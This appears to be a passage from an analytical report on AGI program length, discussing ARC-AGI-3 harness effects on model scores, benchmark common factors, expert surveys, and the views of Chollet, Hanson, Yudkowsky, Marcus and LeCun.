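| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

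The Standard-harness scores for the last three models, 49.8%, 81.2% and 70.3%, come from Faisal's December report. They have weaker support than the rest of the table because ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model and doesn't separate the harnesses. It confirms the 100% for GPT-6.2 and gives 97.72% for Fable 5.2. The Standard-harness scores are plausible, since ARC Prize measured a 37-point gap between the harnesses for GPT-6 Astra in September.

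Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on one harness and slightly behind on the other. Which model looks better at learning new games therefore depends on the harness, which is software outside both models.

### What the added software does

OpenAI investigated the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to interpret the game from scratch each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A screen of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens.

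OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

Both of those scores are for public games, while the official 7.8% is for semi-private ones, so the two settings roughly tripled the score rather than multiplying it by five. Opus 5's 30.2% is also a semi-private score, so OpenAI's 38.3% doesn't show that its model had overtaken Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two figures directly.

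The results for GPT-6 Astra are clearer because they use the same semi-private games throughout. ARC Prize varied how much the model reasoned before acting, and reports the scores and total costs in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
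| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Extra reasoning barely changed the score with the adapter but helped a lot without it, probably because the model then had to reconstruct information it had lost. More reasoning also lowered the total cost, because the model finished games in fewer actions. The adapter supplies no information about the games, so most of the missing 37 points seem to have been lost through poor memory rather than poor understanding.

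A harness written for a particular game, by contrast, may not work on others. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.6 with Duke University, the model scored 97.1% with a hand-built harness on a game the harness's builders knew. The Decoder reports that the same combination scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. People had worked out how to play the first game and written that method into the harness. To cover all 135 games this way, they would have had to repeat that work for each one, and the program would have grown each time.

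Chollet draws the line in a similar place. In his reply to OpenAI, he ruled out harnesses that were built for ARC-AGI-3 or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for the benchmark. This is also a sensible rule for measuring program length, because the code for general memory is added only once, however many tasks the system takes on, while task-specific code accumulates as tasks are added.

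Some harnesses fall between these cases, because they let the model write task-specific code itself. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software vendor Strands Agents, describes giving Opus 5 ordinary programming tools and a full log of the game. The model could search the log, write scripts and test its ideas before acting. It finished every level of the 25 public games and wrote 734 scripts, about 29 per game.

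This fits the version of the ensemble view in which a short program is enough, because the model wrote the specialised scripts itself. The score is less informative, because the public games had been online for months. The company compares this score with Opus 5's official 30.16%, which again comes from different games.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* tested another agent that writes its own search routines in Python. The agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and typically needed 77% as many actions as the human baseline. Giving it a briefing and a map raised its score only slightly, from 59.4% to 63.5%, in one run of each version.

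Hand-made additions can even make a system perform worse. Tufa Labs, one of the winners of an early round of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, used a 27-billion-parameter model with a simple harness. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-crafted tools made results worse, and credited its gains to better underlying models and to letting the model see images. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition in December with a score of 72.56%.

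The best models also seem to build better descriptions of the games. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing down a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of the state. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Opus 4.7 failed in May because its description of the game was wrong, and more memory would not have corrected it. Memory therefore explains much of the gap between the two harnesses, but not the rise on the Standard harness from below 1% to about 80%.

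### Practice on similar games

Some of that rise may come from training on similar games. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March, so companies could prepare later models for it, for instance by building many small games with hidden rules and using reinforcement learning to reward exploration and planning. A model trained this way could improve at this kind of game without becoming much better at learning in general.

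The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* presents the best evidence for this. On Witness, researcher Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5, although on ARC-AGI-3 it scored 30% and Anthropic's Fable-class models only about 20%. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, where Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

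Two of Ning's games suggest why. In one with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, which a player can do only by recognising the type of game. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games but scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

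Their positions are compatible, because practice can give a model both a widely useful way of exploring and shortcuts that work only in familiar games. Nobody can tell from Witness what data Anthropic used, and a single private benchmark is weak evidence about the size of either effect. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the models that scored close to 100%. Those models were tested on games that ARC Prize does not release, so they probably didn't memorise the solutions, but they may well have practised on similar games.

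If so, generality requires more than a little extra software, because practice games are also task-specific material, like the training environments for coding.

### One common factor across benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found this pattern in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They also found a general factor, which is a single number per model that helps to predict all its scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one such factor accounted for about 80% of the variation between models on standard benchmarks.

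Other data suggest that language models' abilities are less unified. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and needed three factors to explain the differences in performance. They called these factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

It is tempting to read a strong common factor as a sign of one general mechanism. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916, in a dispute about human intelligence tests, that this doesn't follow. Suppose that models have 1,000 small abilities that vary independently, and that each test draws equally on a random 800 of them. Any two tests then share about 640 abilities, so their scores have a correlation of about 640 / 800 = 0.8. With 12 such tests, the strongest factor accounts for

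(1 + 11 × 0.8) / 12 ≈ 82%

of the variation. That is about as much as Ruan and colleagues found, yet in this example there is no general ability at all.

Differences in scale can have the same effect. A model trained with ten times as much computing and data has usually been trained on more law and chemistry, so it does better at both even if it uses separate mechanisms for them. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor. A common factor describes how models differ from one another, so to count the mechanisms in one model, researchers have to look inside it, as Merullo and colleagues did.

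A factor also depends on which tests go into it. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On those two benchmarks alone, the models would seem almost equally capable. But on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark, Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44% and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.55%. A difference in harness could explain part of this gap, since the adapter raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points.

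## Expert opinion: surveys, forecasts and the positions behind them

Researchers don't agree that any existing system is generally intelligent, so they have no finished program to measure and must extrapolate from what exists. Some expect a core of about ten lines of code, others a vast collection of separate parts. Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

### What surveys have asked

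The survey most relevant to the dispute comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) collected answers from 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and about a fifth were students. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to The Decoder, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

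Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. If the share who chose the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% is based on answers from roughly 150 to 260 people. That would be enough people if they had been picked at random, but they chose both to take the survey and to answer questions on this topic.

The question's wording matters more than the numbers, because in early 2025 "current approaches" could mean making language models larger, or it could include the reinforcement learning that had recently taught them to write long chains of thought. The answers also don't measure expected program length, since someone who thinks a piece is missing may expect it to take a page of code or a million lines. A breakthrough can also replace existing code instead of adding to it, as the transformer did with the LSTM's.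 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates two easily confused questions, neither of them about program length: whether scaling will keep improving AI, and whether those improvements will lead to general intelligence.

Another AAAI question, which comes closer to counting mechanisms, asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques, such as explicit rules and logic, human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%. It is unclear what this is a percentage of. For example, Stockfish 12's code contains its entire search procedure but makes up only about 2% of the program's size, and the rest is the network's parameters. A minimum of 50% also looks too high for competition mathematics, since OpenAI's language model reached gold-medal standard in 2025 without tools. The figure is defensible only if it includes symbol-like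 mechanisms that training produced inside the network.

A later, smaller survey of 103 researchers, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, found a more even split. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% expected a breakthrough to be necessary for superintelligence, which would far outperform the best human experts.

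The drop from 76% to 52% may not be a response to progress, because the two surveys had different respondents and different questions. With 103 respondents, chance alone could move the figure by almost ten points either way. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About 23 people said AGI already exists, but only about 20 said current methods are enough to reach it.

Small changes in a survey question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation by 2098, although the two outcomes sound nearly identical. The estimate for tasks had been 2061 in the 2016 survey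 and 2047 in the 2023 one, so the surveys are more useful for showing how opinion changes than for predicting when either outcome will happen.

Experts have also been poor at predicting which method would work. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, using the questionnaire in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Almost half chose cognitive science, and fewer chose neural networks. The most general systems since then have been neural networks that draw fairly little on cognitive science.

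### Predictions of a short core

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, has said in interviews that the central algorithm of intelligence may take about ten lines of pseudocode. He has in mind a program that improves itself. His Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will increase its expected reward. Like Levin search, the Gödel machine can be described briefly but is so far impractical, in its case because such proofs are extremely hard to find.

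The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaced the proofs with tests. An AI coding agent rewrote its own software, and the program kept the versions that worked. The agent's score on a set of real programming tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The self-improvement loop is simple, but the agent depended on a large language model that the loop never changed, so most of the system's ability came from outside the loop.

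John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video game Doom, gave a larger figure in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He thought the code for AGI would probably be tens of thousands of lines long, not millions, and that one person could conceivably write it. He expected that only a handful of insights were missing, each simple enough to write on the back of an envelope.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, reportedly thinks AGI might be a codebase of under 10,000 lines that works on a large knowledge base. The source is Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of his March 2026 Lightcone episode, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026).

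| Forecaster | Predicted length | Size at 50 characters a line | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber | about 10 lines of pseudocode | 500 bytes | the code needed to make the pseudocode run |
| Chollet | under 10,000 lines | under 500 kilobytes | the knowledge base |
| Carmack | tens of thousands of lines | roughly 0.5 to 5 megabytes | what the system learns |

At this rate the human genome could hold about 15 million lines, so all three forecasts fit easily within the brain's limit. The forecasts also differ less than they appear to, because one line of pseudocode, such as "train the network on the data", can take many lines of code to implement. In microgpt, that step takes most of the program's 200 lines.

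All three claims are about the learning program, Chollet's most explicitly. He separates an engine that produces and uses knowledge from the knowledge itself. The summary compares the engine to the scientific method, which can be described on a page even though its results fill libraries. The learning program stays short however large the knowledge base becomes, provided the engine builds the base itself. Otherwise people have to fill it by hand, as they did with Cyc.

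Chollet's company, Ndea, is trying to build such an engine. The engine looks for the shortest symbolic program that explains the data, instead of adjusting millions of parameters. Its search method, "symbolic descent", is meant to do what gradient-based training does for neural networks. Chollet hopes the resulting systems will need far less data and computing. According to Summify, he puts the chance of success at around 10 to 15%.

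Existing code is consistent with the forecasts of length so far, unless the program includes the training environments for reinforcement learning. Carmack's idea that a single person could do the work looks less accurate, since large companies built the leading models of 2026. But that is due more to the cost of computing, data and failed experiments than to the length of the final code.

Chollet's case for a different kind of learner has weakened. According to Summify, he presented ARC-AGI-3 as more resistant to the techniques that had beaten ARC-AGI-2. Six months later GPT-6 Astra, a large model of the kind he wants to replace, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. That score doesn't count against his figure of 10,000 lines of code, because a language model's training code may also be short.

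### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Their answers depended on where they thought an intelligent system's power comes from.

Hanson thought that general intelligence comes mostly from content, meaning many specific pieces of knowledge and skill, and less from overall design. In his post *I Heart CYC*, he praised Lenat for taking this view seriously. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. A city works well because of countless details, he argued, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one town suddenly outgrow all the others. He therefore expected AI to improve through many contributions from many teams, which would share and trade their results, with no small team getting far ahead.

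Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into design could let a system acquire content for itself. He pointed out that human brains resemble chimpanzee brains and are only a few times larger, yet only humans have built rockets. On this view, a project with the right insights might go from modest ability to overwhelming superiority in weeks or even hours. He was dismissive of Cyc, whose statements he did not regard as real understanding.

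Hanson was mainly talking about the content of a trained system, and Yudkowsky about the program that acquires that content. Both can be right about complexity, because a short program can produce a system that holds an enormous amount of content. They still disagree about where the content comes from and how quickly one project can collect it.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go without human games. Yudkowsky saw it as evidence for his side, because a simple design had quickly overtaken centuries of human knowledge about the game. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, and that good tools for narrow tasks are nothing new. To be persuaded, he would have needed to see a simple design do well at a very wide range of tasks.

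Language models have since come much closer to meeting that demand. One learning program now produces systems that write code, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games, and almost nobody types in facts as Cyc's staff did. This favours Yudkowsky on the length of the program. But the models got most of their content from text that people wrote over centuries, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. No project has left the others behind either. Models from three companies passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3 between September and November 2026. A sudden leap could still happen, so the forecast about speed remains open.

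Yudkowsky once held a very different view of design. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002 and published in 2007, he accused AI researchers of "physics envy", a wish to explain intelligence with one simple principle. He described a mind as a system of interdependent parts on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Each level had its own specialised machinery, and he expected that designers would have to build much of it deliberately.

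This earlier view is about distinct mechanisms. The paper suggested, for example, that an AI might need a special modality for program code, as people have one for vision. The view also implies a long learning program, because people would have to write the mechanisms. Hanson's many parts do not imply this, since a system could learn them. Language models process code with the same layers they use for ordinary text and are very good at it. Training can still create specialised parts within those layers, but nobody has to design them.

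### An ensemble of narrow optimisers

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* tentatively favours the view that general intelligence is an ensemble of narrow problem-solvers. This is mainly a claim about how many mechanisms general intelligence involves.

The essay's best evidence comes from face recognition. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces, but by nine months they are better with human faces. According to the essay, a fully general algorithm would not narrow in this way. The essay also mentions people who can no longer recognise faces but still recognise objects, and rare cases of the reverse.

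These cases show that the adult brain has separate machinery for faces, but they are weaker evidence about how the brain acquires it. A general learner with limited capacity would probably also lose the ability to make distinctions it rarely needs, and few babies need to tell monkeys apart. The essay concedes that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille. So a single learning method might produce much of the ensemble.

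The essay also predicts that if general intelligence is compact, getting better at predicting one domain should help in many others, whereas if it is an ensemble, each domain needs its own learning. The evidence is mixed. Cowsik and colleagues found that training on self-generated programs helped networks predict text, images and music, and the mathematical Olympiad models did better than specialised ones without a geometry engine. But Claude Opus 5 improved much less on the private games of Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, which looks more like domain-by-domain learning.

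The essay also suggests that in an ensemble world, the returns on making AI more intelligent might fall so fast that investors would put their money elsewhere. This forecast has held up less well. Fortune (2025) described hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI hardware and energy, so investors have not been discouraged, though they can be wrong.

In a more recent version of the many-parts view, *Position* (2026) argues that enlarging a single model brings diminishing gains and that systems of cooperating agents are a more promising path to AGI. Whether such a system is more complex than a single model depends on how much its agents differ. Ten copies of the same model have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity as one, because a program can contain the model once and print it ten times, adding only the agents' separate instructions and the code that lets them communicate. Ten agents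 with separately written programs would be more complex. Even with identical copies, running all ten takes about ten times as much computation as running one.

### Marcus on innate structure

Gary Marcus argues that learning needs a richer starting point than most neural networks have. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he held that minds manipulate symbols, which requires variables and a way to represent individuals separately from the kinds they belong to. In a 2018 paper on AlphaZero, he listed ten abilities that might have to be built in, including representations of objects, places and causes. He favours systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation.

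Marcus's claim concerns inductive bias and the number of built-in mechanisms, and doesn't necessarily imply a long program. If each of the ten abilities took 1,000 lines of code, the total would be 10,000, about Chollet's limit. Marcus and Carmack could therefore both be right about the code.

The experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Li and Webb suggest that training alone can produce variables, which is evidence against Marcus's view that they must be built in. But those experiments used very simple rules, and the learned variables were imperfect, so Marcus could still argue that built-in variables would work more reliably.

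R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes an October 2025 keynote in which he also compared scaling laws to Moore's law, as observed regularities that need not continue, and said the trend was already fading. He was right that nothing guarantees the trend, but from February 2026, four months after the keynote, the loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times as fast as before.

Whether scaling alone can produce AGI is harder to judge, because companies have also added reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and tools that run code. Marcus can count these additions as the symbolic help he asked for, while his opponents can count them as part of the current approach. There is a similar dispute over Sam Altman's remark that there is probably another architecture to find that would be as big an advance as the transformer was over the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we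 need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats the remark as a retreat. It has little bearing on program length, because a new architecture could be as short as the one it replaced.

Marcus offered a clearer test in 2022, when he challenged Elon Musk to a bet that AI would not manage at least three of five tasks by the end of 2029. One task is to turn arbitrary published proofs from ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check. Another is to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The deadline is three years away, so the prediction remains open.

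### LeCun on specialisation and world models

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues in a 2026 paper with Goldfeder and colleagues that general intelligence does not exist. He separately claims that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, he said that a completely different approach is needed (Fortune, 2026).

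The paper's alternative to AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at any important human task. It would specialise in whatever it had learned. The ability to learn such a wide range of tasks is close to what general intelligence means in this report. The paper's objection therefore applies to a trained system that does everything equally well, and is compatible with a general learning program that produces specialists. Much of LeCun's disagreement with Demis Hassabis over the word "general" disappears once the trained system is distinguished from the learning program. Hassabis is not simply a defender of language models, since he said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

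LeCun's 2022 proposal has six main modules, including a perception system, a short-term memory and a world model that predicts the consequences of actions. Most would learn from data, while a hard-wired component would supply basic drives. The design has more modules than a plain language model but far fewer than Minsky's hundreds, and it doesn't obviously need a long program.

LeCun's predictions about what models cannot learn from text have a poor record. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year. Claude Fable 5.2's progress in controlling simulated robots is further evidence against a strict limit, although that model also uses images. LeCun may still be right that a world model would learn such things from far less data, because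 the success of models trained on very large amounts of data does not refute that claim.

### Where the disagreement remains

Several of these people expect that current AI lacks something important, but few of them expect it to take much code. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* says the sceptics share a belief that evolution gave human minds a fundamental ingredient that language models lack. A single missing ingredient sounds more like a few new pages of code than thousands of separate inventions. Chollet and LeCun are therefore closer to the people who want to scale language models than to Minsky on the length of the learning program.

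The disagreement is mainly about how much data and computing general intelligence needs. Chollet thinks a better learner could manage with much less of both, and children do learn language from far fewer words than any large model. But nobody has demonstrated an artificial learner with that efficiency across many domains. If Ndea or LeCun's new company succeeds, the result could be a short program that also takes little computing to run. If neither does, the reason may be that generality requires a lot of data and computing.

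Separating the measures does not settle whether people will have to keep supplying facts, expert examples or practice environments for each new domain, a question that arises from both Hanson's position and the ensemble argument. To answer it, companies would have to publish how much domain-specific work went into each new ability and whether that amount is falling. Yudkowsky's side predicts that it will fall steeply as systems learn to gather their own content, while Hanson's side predicts that the work will continue, spread over many people and firms.
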